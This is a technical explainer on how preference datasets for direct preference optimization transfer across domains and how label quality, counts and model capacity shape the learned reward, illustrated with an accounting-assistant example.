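# How well preference datasets for direct preference optimization transfer to new domains, and how their quality limits the learned reward

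## Preference data, DPO and what it means to transfer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on a preference dataset, a list of prompts with two responses each, in which an annotator has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had until then used to fit chatbots to people's wishes. Gathering comparisons costs money, and Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets where they could. A team that does so trains its model on one kind of conversation (the source domain) and uses it for another (the target domain). Whether the training still helps there depends on what the pairs contain and on what the model learns from them through the DPO loss.

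### What a preference pair records

In an invented but typical pair from a general chat dataset, the prompt is "What is the difference between a debit card and a credit card?" One response is "A debit card takes money straight from your account, while a credit card lets you borrow it and pay it back later. If you're on a budget, debit is usually the safer pick!" The other is "Debit draws on your balance; credit is a loan." The annotator prefers the first, so it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

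The dataset records the three texts and which of the two responses the annotator preferred, but not why. The annotator may have liked the explanation, the budgeting tip, the friendly tone or simply the length, and this pair alone can't show which of these mattered. Suppose a company uses a few tens of thousands of such pairs to train the assistant in its accounting software. The model might learn to explain things in plain words, which would help customers, or to add cheerful tips, which would distract a bookkeeper halfway through a tax return.

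Many preference labels come from people. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used to train a dialogue model, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two machine-written responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. Language models also supply labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one method in which a stronger outside model judges responses in place of a human, and another in which the model being trained rates its own responses for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

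Whoever does the labelling, preference datasets usually don't show how strongly raters agreed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets at the time either used a single rater or published only the majority verdict. When only the majority verdict is published, a pair that split the raters almost evenly looks the same as a unanimous one.

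### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such data one needs an assumption that connects choices to some underlying quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

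$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The annotator has a 50% chance of picking either response when their rewards are equal, a 73% chance of picking the higher-reward response when the difference is 1, and an 88% chance when it is 2.

RLHF uses this formula to train a separate scoring model, the explicit reward model. The developer takes a language model, adds a layer that outputs one number, and trains the whole model until the chosen responses in the dataset score higher than the rejected ones. In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the language model to make high-scoring responses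 more likely.

DPO reaches the same goal without the separate model, and the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the objective that RLHF maximises. Write $\pi$ for the policy, the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy, a frozen starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. The objective is reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

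$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy with the reward:

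$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

For any one prompt $x$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi_r$, which makes the divergence zero. But the normalising constant $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response to the prompt, so it cannot be computed in practice.

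The trick is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can report. Replace the ideal policy with the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. With $y_w$ for the chosen and $y_l$ for the rejected response, the DPO loss is

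$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward of a response $y$ is $\beta \log \rho(y)$, which is high if training has made the response much more probable than it was at the start. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But a mislabelled pair looks the same in the loss as a pair that the policy has got wrong, so it also receives a large weight.

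Chen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of beta. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, perfect training multiplies the reference policy's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. If three in four raters prefer the chosen response, the odds triple at a beta of 1 and grow by a factor of about 59,000 at a beta of 0.1. If every rater agrees, the factor is infinite, and in a dataset with one rater per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Chen and colleagues warn against treating such a label as certain, since more opinions need to be sampled. In practice, training stops far short of the theoretical optimum, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Xiao and colleagues report in their survey that lowering beta generally improves results up to a point, below which the model degrades badly.

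### Only differences within one prompt count

Because $Z(x)$ cancels, preference pairs determine a reward only up to an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to one prompt does not change the predicted preferences, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the optimal policy either. So if an answer about payroll has an implicit reward of 2 and an answer about pasta has a reward of 1, it does not follow that the payroll answer is better.

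Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how this affects data filtering with explicit reward models. They kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts and checked the human helpfulness ratings of that set. Subtracting the mean score of separately written responses to the same prompt from each score leaves every within-prompt ranking intact, but it lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also trained matched models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without it ranked slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected a set rated 0.118 points lower. A team that wants to rank accounting answers across many questions therefore needs some signal beyond preference pairs.

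### Explicit and implicit rewards compared

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and use the same preference pairs and loss. But an explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas an implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of the individual tokens, the word fragments that make up the response.

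The larger practical difference is in the training setup. According to Xiao and colleagues, standard RLHF holds four models in memory and keeps generating new responses during training. DPO holds two and trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy gets no feedback on responses missing from the dataset. Their survey rates RLHF's out-of-distribution generalisation as strong and DPO's as weak.

Whether an implicit or an explicit reward generalises better evidently depends on what has changed between training and use. The case for explicit rewards rests partly on *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which found that the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average, and 7% at most, relative to an explicit reward model across five settings with shifted data. Razin and colleagues used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained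 on general chat. The explicit reward ranked more held-out chat pairs correctly (75.2% against 64.6%), but the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code (72.0% against 62.1%).

### Four things that can change

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) treats a preference dataset as a mixture of groups and splits each group's data into three factors: how often each prompt occurs, which pair of responses goes with it, and which of the two the annotator prefers. Training and use can differ in any of these factors or in the proportions of the mixture.

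| Kind of shift | What differs | In the general chat data | In the accounting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | The questions | Recipes, travel, homework | Bank reconciliation, payroll, VAT returns |
| Response shift | The responses, for similar questions | Conversational paragraphs from various older chatbots | Numbered steps, menu names and journal entries from the company's own model |
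| Preference shift | The verdict on the same pair | Annotators favour the friendly, thorough response | Bookkeepers favour the short, exact one |
| Group shift | The proportions of user groups or task types | Mostly casual users, a few business owners | Mostly bookkeepers, a few casual users |

Jian and Yang point out that standard DPO assumes preferences follow the same distribution in training and in use. Their method guards against group, prompt and preference shift, but leaves the response pairs unchanged on the ground that an offline dataset fixes them. This describes the data reasonably well but not the trained policy, which writes its own responses, and DPO changes what it writes. Response shift can therefore appear even if the policy is used only in the source domain.

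Telling the four apart matters because fixing one may not fix another. Collecting real accounting questions addresses prompt shift, but if the same chat annotators label the answers, the labels will still reflect their taste for friendliness, and the preference shift remains. Group shift and preference shift can also be hard to tell apart. If bookkeepers and casual users disagree about the same pair and the dataset does not record who labelled what, a change in the mix of users looks like a change in their preferences. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that conventional DPO treats annotators as uniform and so tends to skew the model towards the majority. In the example, most annotators are casual users, but few of the company's customers are.

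Some experiments isolate individual shifts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), for instance, compared reward models under shifts in the prompt alone, in the response alone and in both. In practice, moving from chat to accounting usually involves all four shifts at once, so one cannot tell from a single drop in score which of them caused it.

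### Three results that go by the name of transfer

A claim that a preference dataset "transfers" may rest on any of three measurements.

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward scores the chosen response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half. The model being tested writes neither response, so the test measures only how well it ranks them. The company would collect pairs of accounting answers, have bookkeepers mark the better one in each pair, and count how often the implicit reward scores that answer higher.

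Win rate evaluates the policy's responses. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it as the probability that a judge prefers the tested model's response to another model's response to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and responses. Rafailov and colleagues used it to test a policy on news articles after training it on forum posts. The third measurement, the benchmark score, does not involve preferences and is the share of questions with known answers, or of tasks a program can check, that the model gets right.

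A common summary of any of these measures is the generalisation gap, the score in the source domain minus the score in the target domain. The gap can mislead when the pairs in one domain are easier to judge. For the implicit rewards of Razin and colleagues, the gap between chat and the mathematics and code pairs is −7.4 percentage points (64.6% minus 72.0%). This is probably because the mathematics and code pairs, with one right and one wrong answer, were easier to tell apart than two passable chat replies, not because the reward improved outside its training domain.

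An implicit reward can rank answers accurately even when the policy cannot generate a correct one. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward identified the valid one in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly above the explicit reward model's 98.0%. When asked to produce routes, the same model generated no valid ones. A policy can score correct answers above wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ without raising their probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference policy gave correct answers a chance of one in a trillion, even a 20,000-fold increase would raise it to only one in 50 million. Similarly, an accounting assistant could recognise the correct journal entry between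 two candidates but be unable to write one.

A milder version of the problem affects ordinary chat. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response 100 times the probability of the chosen one, and training triples the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's. The implicit reward now favours the chosen response, so the pair counts as correct, but the policy is still about 17 times as likely to write the rejected response. Chen and colleagues therefore measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined stayed below 60%. In a DPO run on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly had been corrected by the time validation loss reached its minimum.

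They also tracked win rate during training. While the model stayed close to the reference policy, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling, but win rate fell. This result comes from one small model, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses, so the point at which win rate began to fall will not carry over to other systems. In those systems too, however, a falling loss on held-out pairs does not guarantee better responses.

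*Preference learning made easy* (2025) concludes that win rate is the only evaluation of a generative model that preference data can ground without further assumptions, and that DPO does not directly optimise it. This supports using win rate within the source domain, but is less helpful under preference shift, because the preferences that ground the measure come from the original annotators. Win rate also depends on the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, human raters preferred those from DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned concision and 47% when they did not, which reversed the ranking. Without that mention, it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Such a judge might therefore approve of a chat-trained policy whose long, agreeable answers about VAT irritate customers.

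Benchmark scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they miss most of what the preference pairs were meant to teach. Chen and colleagues note that tests of knowledge and logic largely fail to capture qualities such as helpfulness. Scores can even fall as a model gets better at satisfying preferences. Xiao and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which a model improves on the alignment objective but drops below its SFT starting point on other tasks. For the accounting company, this could mean an assistant whose explanations customers prefer but whose depreciation schedules contain more errors than before.

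## Working out which reward a dataset teaches

The preference pairs largely determine, before training begins, what reward DPO will learn. Under one simplifying assumption, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for that reward using only each response's share of the chosen responses to a prompt and its share of the rejected ones.

### The frequency ratio

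Write $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ for the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ for its share of the rejected responses. The assumption is that the two responses in a pair are independent draws, so knowing the chosen one gives no hint about the rejected one. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

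Pan and colleagues prove this by differentiating the loss, but the odds within pairs lead to the same place. Take two responses, $A$ and $B$, to the same prompt. Pairs with $A$ chosen and $B$ rejected occur with frequency $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and pairs with the opposite label occur with frequency $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. When the two meet, the odds that $A$ wins are therefore

$$\frac{\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)}{\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)} = \frac{\pi_w(A)/\pi_l(A)}{\pi_w(B)/\pi_l(B)}$$

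DPO predicts these odds as the exponential of the difference in implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, between the two responses. Its loss on such pairs is lowest when the predicted odds equal the observed odds, which holds for every pair if each response's reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. Setting the implicit reward equal to this value and solving for $\pi$ gives the formula above.

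The dataset thus teaches the log of the frequency ratio, up to the usual offset for each prompt, whatever the annotators meant. This derivation does not need the Bradley-Terry model. An explicit reward model with unlimited capacity, trained with the same loss on the same pairs, would learn the same log ratio. It therefore seems too strong to infer from the derivation, as Pan and colleagues do, that DPO may depart from RLHF when no hidden score lies behind the annotators' choices.

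Suppose responses to the bank card question come in two types, with and without a budgeting tip, and those with a tip make up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, a response with a tip is chosen over one without in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), and the reverse happens in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The remaining 48% have the same type on both sides and don't affect the comparison. The odds in favor of the tip are therefore 36 to 16, or 2.25 to 1, so the reward is ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 higher for a response with a tip.

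If the reference policy writes both types equally often, the optimal policy's odds of including the tip are 2.25 to 1 at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.1, that ratio is raised to the tenth power, which gives odds of about 3,300 to 1. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for beta, so a 60:40 imbalance would turn into near-certainty if training reached the optimum. If the reference policy's odds were instead 100 to 1 against tips, the same pairs would leave the odds at 44 to 1 against them at a beta of 1, but 33 to 1 in favour at a beta of 0.1.

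Almost every real response is unique, so an analyst has to count traits rather than individual responses. This method is accurate only if responses that share a trait have roughly the same frequency ratio.

### When the draws are not independent

Many datasets violate the independence assumption. Suppose every pair has one response with a tip and one without, and annotators pick the tip 60% of the time. Tips still make up 60% of chosen and 40% of rejected responses, but the odds within pairs are now 1.5 to 1, and the reward gap is 0.41, half as large as before. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum is 58 to 1 instead of 3,300 to 1. Anyone auditing a dataset should therefore count how often one type of response beats the other in pairs that contain both, since the overall shares can mislead.

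The assumption fits better when the chosen and rejected responses have different writers. In pseudo-labelling, for example, a stronger model writes the chosen responses and a weaker one can write the rejected ones. The log ratio then measures how strongly a response's text suggests that the stronger model wrote it.

This may not be what the developer wanted. Say the stronger model treats VAT correctly in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 70%, while the stronger model advises the user to consult an accountant in 60% and the weaker one in 20%. If the two traits are independent within each model, their rewards add up:

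- Correct VAT treatment is worth $\ln\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.7/0.3} = 0.54$.
- Advice to consult an accountant is worth $\ln\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.2/0.8} = 1.79$.

A wrong response that includes the advice scores 1.25 higher than a correct one that omits it. Length and formatting can affect the reward in the same way.

Pan and colleagues note that when the rejected responses come from the reference policy itself, the optimal policy at a beta of 1 reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. At a lower beta, it overshoots that distribution. For example, if 50% of the reference policy's responses and 60% of the chosen responses include a tip, 98% of the optimal policy's responses include one at a beta of 0.1.

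One can also run the calculation in reverse, as Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, did. They assumed that the chosen responses come from the reference policy, which is roughly true when a developer has already fine-tuned the model on them, and worked out which rejected responses would lead DPO to a given target policy $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

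The frequency-ratio formula gives the same answer. Suppose the accounting company wants to cut tips from 50% of responses to 10%. At a beta of 1, 90% of the rejected responses should contain a tip. At a beta of 0.1, only 55% should, so a difference of five percentage points between chosen and rejected responses is enough to specify the whole change. Won and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data with a known target policy, and DPO came closer to the target than four other preference losses.

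Independent draws also guarantee that a single reward fits the odds of every pair, but real choices may not fit any single reward. If annotators prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each by 60 to 40, no set of rewards reproduces all three results, and DPO can only fit them approximately. The fit is also approximate when the labels are perfectly consistent but the model cannot represent the reward behind them.

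### Rewards that the model cannot express

So far we have assumed that the policy can give any response any probability. A real language model computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. The model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible combinations of prompt and response. Most conceivable reward functions therefore have no counterpart among the implicit rewards the model can express.

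Statisticians call a problem misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of candidate answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in that situation. They assume that the labels follow Bradley-Terry with some true reward $r^*$, and that there are enough labels to remove sampling noise. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rewards that the model can express. DPO then finds

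$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \;\sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\big\|\, p_r(y \succ y')\big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that annotators prefer $y$, $p_r$ is the probability predicted by the reward $r$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between them. The result follows because the DPO loss on each comparison equals this mismatch plus the randomness of the true labels, which training cannot change. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards, weighted by the comparison counts.

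If the model can express the true reward, it can bring every term to zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO fits the rare comparisons less well in order to fit the common ones better. This affects transfer because the counts come from the source domain. If the company's dataset contains fifty chat comparisons for every accounting comparison and the model cannot fit both, it will mostly fit the chat annotators' preferences.

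### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues built a very small example in which this goes badly wrong. One prompt has three possible responses, which we can call brief, complete and off-topic, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The reference policy generates each response a third of the time.

The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the brief, complete and third responses probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the brief response more likely and the complete one less likely. Apart from a common offset, the implicit rewards are $a$, $-a$ and 0, where $a = \beta\theta$. No value of $a$ matches the rewards 2, 3 and 1, but any negative value gives the complete response the highest reward.

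Let $n_{bc}$, $n_{bo}$ and $n_{co}$ be the counts for brief against complete, brief against off-topic, and complete against off-topic. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$2n_{bc}\big[\sigma(2a) - 0.269\big] + n_{bo}\big[\sigma(a) - 0.731\big] + n_{co}\big[\sigma(a) - 0.119\big] = 0$$

Each bracket is a predicted probability minus the true one. The true probabilities come from the reward differences. The brief response beats the complete one with probability $\sigma(2-3) = 0.269$ and the off-topic one with probability $\sigma(2-1) = 0.731$, and the off-topic response beats the complete one with probability $\sigma(1-3) = 0.119$. The factor of 2 appears because the gap between brief and complete is $2a$.

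With ten comparisons of each kind, the condition reduces to $\sigma(2a) + \sigma(a) = 0.694$, and the solution is $a \approx -0.43$. If the dataset instead contains 50 comparisons of brief with off-topic and 5 of each other kind, the condition becomes $10\,\sigma(2a) + 55\,\sigma(a) = 39.84$, and the solution is $a \approx +0.40$.

| Comparison | True probability | Predicted with equal counts | Predicted with skewed counts |
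|---|---|---|---|
| Brief beats complete | 27% | 30% | 69% |
| Brief beats off-topic | 73% | 39% | 60% |
| Off-topic beats complete | 12% | 39% | 60% |

With skewed counts, the model reverses both comparisons that involve the best response in order to get the common comparison roughly right. At a beta of 1, the policy writes the complete response 21% of the time, down from a third, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.90. With equal counts, the complete response rises to 48% and the average reward to 2.17. The annotators have the same preferences in both cases, and both datasets include all three responses. The policy's favourite changes from the complete response to the brief one once comparisons of brief with off-topic are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds.

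A low beta makes the mistake more extreme. With a beta of 0.1, the same $a$ of 0.40 gives a $\theta$ of 4, and the policy writes the brief response 98% of the time.

Much of the wider analysis by Gopalan and colleagues relies on a large-beta approximation. A large beta keeps the policy near the reference policy, where implicit rewards are nearly linear in the parameters, and the error of treating them as linear shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$. The projection result holds at any beta. The two values of $a$ also hold at any beta, because the rewards in this example are exactly linear apart from the common offset.

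### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that, in RLHF, different rewards can lead to the same best policy when the policy has limited capacity. In the example, as long as the policy stays near the reference policy, the best $\theta$ depends only on the difference in reward between the brief and the complete response. Adding the same amount to both rewards, or any amount to the off-topic response's reward, doesn't change the best $\theta$.

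AuxDPO exploits this freedom. It gives every response in the training data an auxiliary offset $\delta$ and trains the offsets along with the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

A constraint allows only those offsets that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. For the three responses, the true reward now splits into a part that the policy can express and a part that the offsets absorb:

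$$(2,\,3,\,1) = (-0.5,\;0.5,\;0) + (2.5,\;2.5,\;1)$$

Every comparison fits exactly, so the counts no longer matter. AuxDPO reaches −0.50 with both equal and skewed counts, and the average reward is 2.20.

The large-beta approximation limits this result. At a beta of 1, the $\theta$ that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is about −1.0, so AuxDPO favours the right response but moves $\theta$ only half as far as it should. Developers typically use betas even further from the range that the theory covers.

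Gopalan and colleagues tested transfer directly by training language models on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset, and testing them on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 25.4% correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. With preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In law, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 23.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. In business, the closest of these subjects to the accounting assistant's work, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.0% with DPO and to 30.0% with AuxDPO.

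They also measured ranking accuracy, using three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two test sets, and training data from inside or outside the test domain. AuxDPO beat ordinary DPO in all twelve combinations, though IPO, another DPO variant, beat AuxDPO in one. The gap between AuxDPO and DPO was largest for the smallest model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. In relative terms, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered that model's accuracy by 8%, while training with AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

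Two patterns in the results support misspecification as the cause. AuxDPO's advantage was larger outside the training domain than inside it, and it was also large when training could change only the last layer or a small adapter, which restricts the rewards the model can express. A company that fine-tunes with small adapters may therefore gain more from AuxDPO than one that trains the whole model.

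But with billions of trainable parameters and far fewer training responses, usually only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and stop the offsets from shrinking to zero, so some of the gain may come from this looser version and not from the mechanism in their theorem. AuxDPO also used more memory than DPO in their 8-billion-parameter runs, occupying about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, against 29 GiB for DPO.

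### When a separate reward model does better

Two-stage RLHF can avoid the three-response failure if its explicit reward model has enough capacity. The reward model would learn the rewards 2, 3 and 1 whatever the counts, and reinforcement learning would then find the best $\theta$. This helps only if the reward model is more capable than the policy's implicit reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compared two-stage RLHF with DPO in separate cases, depending on which part is too weak. They assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

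| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy is too weak** | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well | Either method can win |

When the reward model is too weak, RLHF loses information while fitting it to the labels and cannot recover that information while training the policy. DPO instead fits the policy to the labels directly. Reward models can be much smaller than the policies they are used to train. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

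When the reward model and the policy are both too weak, the outcome depends on which of them learns the better reward. If they can express exactly the same rewards, reinforcement learning and DPO perform equally well. In the three-response example, a reward model restricted to $a$, $-a$ and 0 would learn the same value as DPO, −0.43 or +0.40, and reinforcement learning would reproduce DPO's policy, including its mistake.

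Online DPO, which generates new pairs from the policy during training, can beat both methods in that tied case. It does not always help when only the policy is too weak. Shi and colleagues constructed such a case where it did no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme meant to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

Which of these situations is most common in practice? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the weak part, even when the two models are the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to know how promising each unfinished response is. The value of an intermediate token $y_t$ is

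$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

where $s$ is the next token as the reference policy would write it, and the value of the last token is the true reward. The formula therefore mixes the reward with the reference policy's own habits.

Suppose the assistant has begun a journal entry, and a correct entry earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At a beta of 0.1, the value of the partial entry is 0.77 if the reference policy would finish it correctly 10% of the time, and 0.93 if it would do so 50% of the time. The policy has to learn different numbers in the two cases, even though the reward for a correct entry is the same. So a reward that depends on just a few features of the response can become a complicated target for DPO.

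When data is limited, this complexity increases error. Shi and colleagues analysed a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's cannot fall below the order of $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's bound is roughly three times as large, ignoring constant factors.

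However, the proof's bound for the reward model requires an estimator that searches directly for sparse solutions, which takes a lot of computation. For a faster estimator, the guaranteed error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error applies once $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, and with that much data the faster estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The theory therefore shows that a separate reward model can need less data, but not that the usual training procedure achieves this.

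Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and a safety preference dataset. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better whenever the reward model was weak, even if the policy was weak too. They attribute the result with both weakened to an especially weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, explicit reward models learned better rewards than DPO as the data shrank. These results agree with the theory, but the models are small by current standards and the researchers imposed the weaknesses themselves.

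The same reasoning may explain some conflicting results in earlier studies. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model, trained from GPT-2 Large for only three epochs. They also cite later comparisons in which RLHF beat DPO when it had a good reward model or a perfect reward signal. They expect explicit rewards to usually be better, but this fits less well with the mathematics and code results of Razin and colleagues, where the implicit reward ranked more pairs correctly. A team choosing between the methods would benefit from training both kinds of reward on its own pairs and comparing them before running reinforcement learning.

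## Checking a dataset for wrong labels and misleading cues

Explicit and implicit rewards are both learned from the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Random errors weaken the learned reward. Systematic errors can make it favour the wrong responses. Correct labels can also do this if an irrelevant feature, such as length, correlates with the better answer.

### What random errors do to the reward

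Suppose annotators prefer response $A$ to $B$ with probability $p$, and careless clicks then reverse a random share $e$ of the labels. The dataset will show $A$ as the chosen response with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same model of noise. DPO fits the log-odds of $p'$ rather than $p$. Even if every annotator prefers $A$, $p'$ is only $1-e$, so the largest reward gap the data supports is $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.

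| Share flipped | Largest gap | Gap for a true 60% preference | Gap for a true 90% preference | Gap for a true 99% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

When 20% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference looks like a 74% preference. Strong preferences shrink the most. A response would need twelve traits that 60% of annotators like to outweigh one trait that 99% like if the labels were clean, but only six with 20% of them flipped.

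The limit arises because DPO weights each pair by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the opposite label. If 20 of 100 similar pairs have flipped labels, the reward gap stops growing when it reaches 1.39. At that point, each of the 80 correct pairs has a weight of 0.2 and each of the 20 flipped pairs has a weight of 0.8, so both groups have a total weight of 16 and push the gap in opposite directions.

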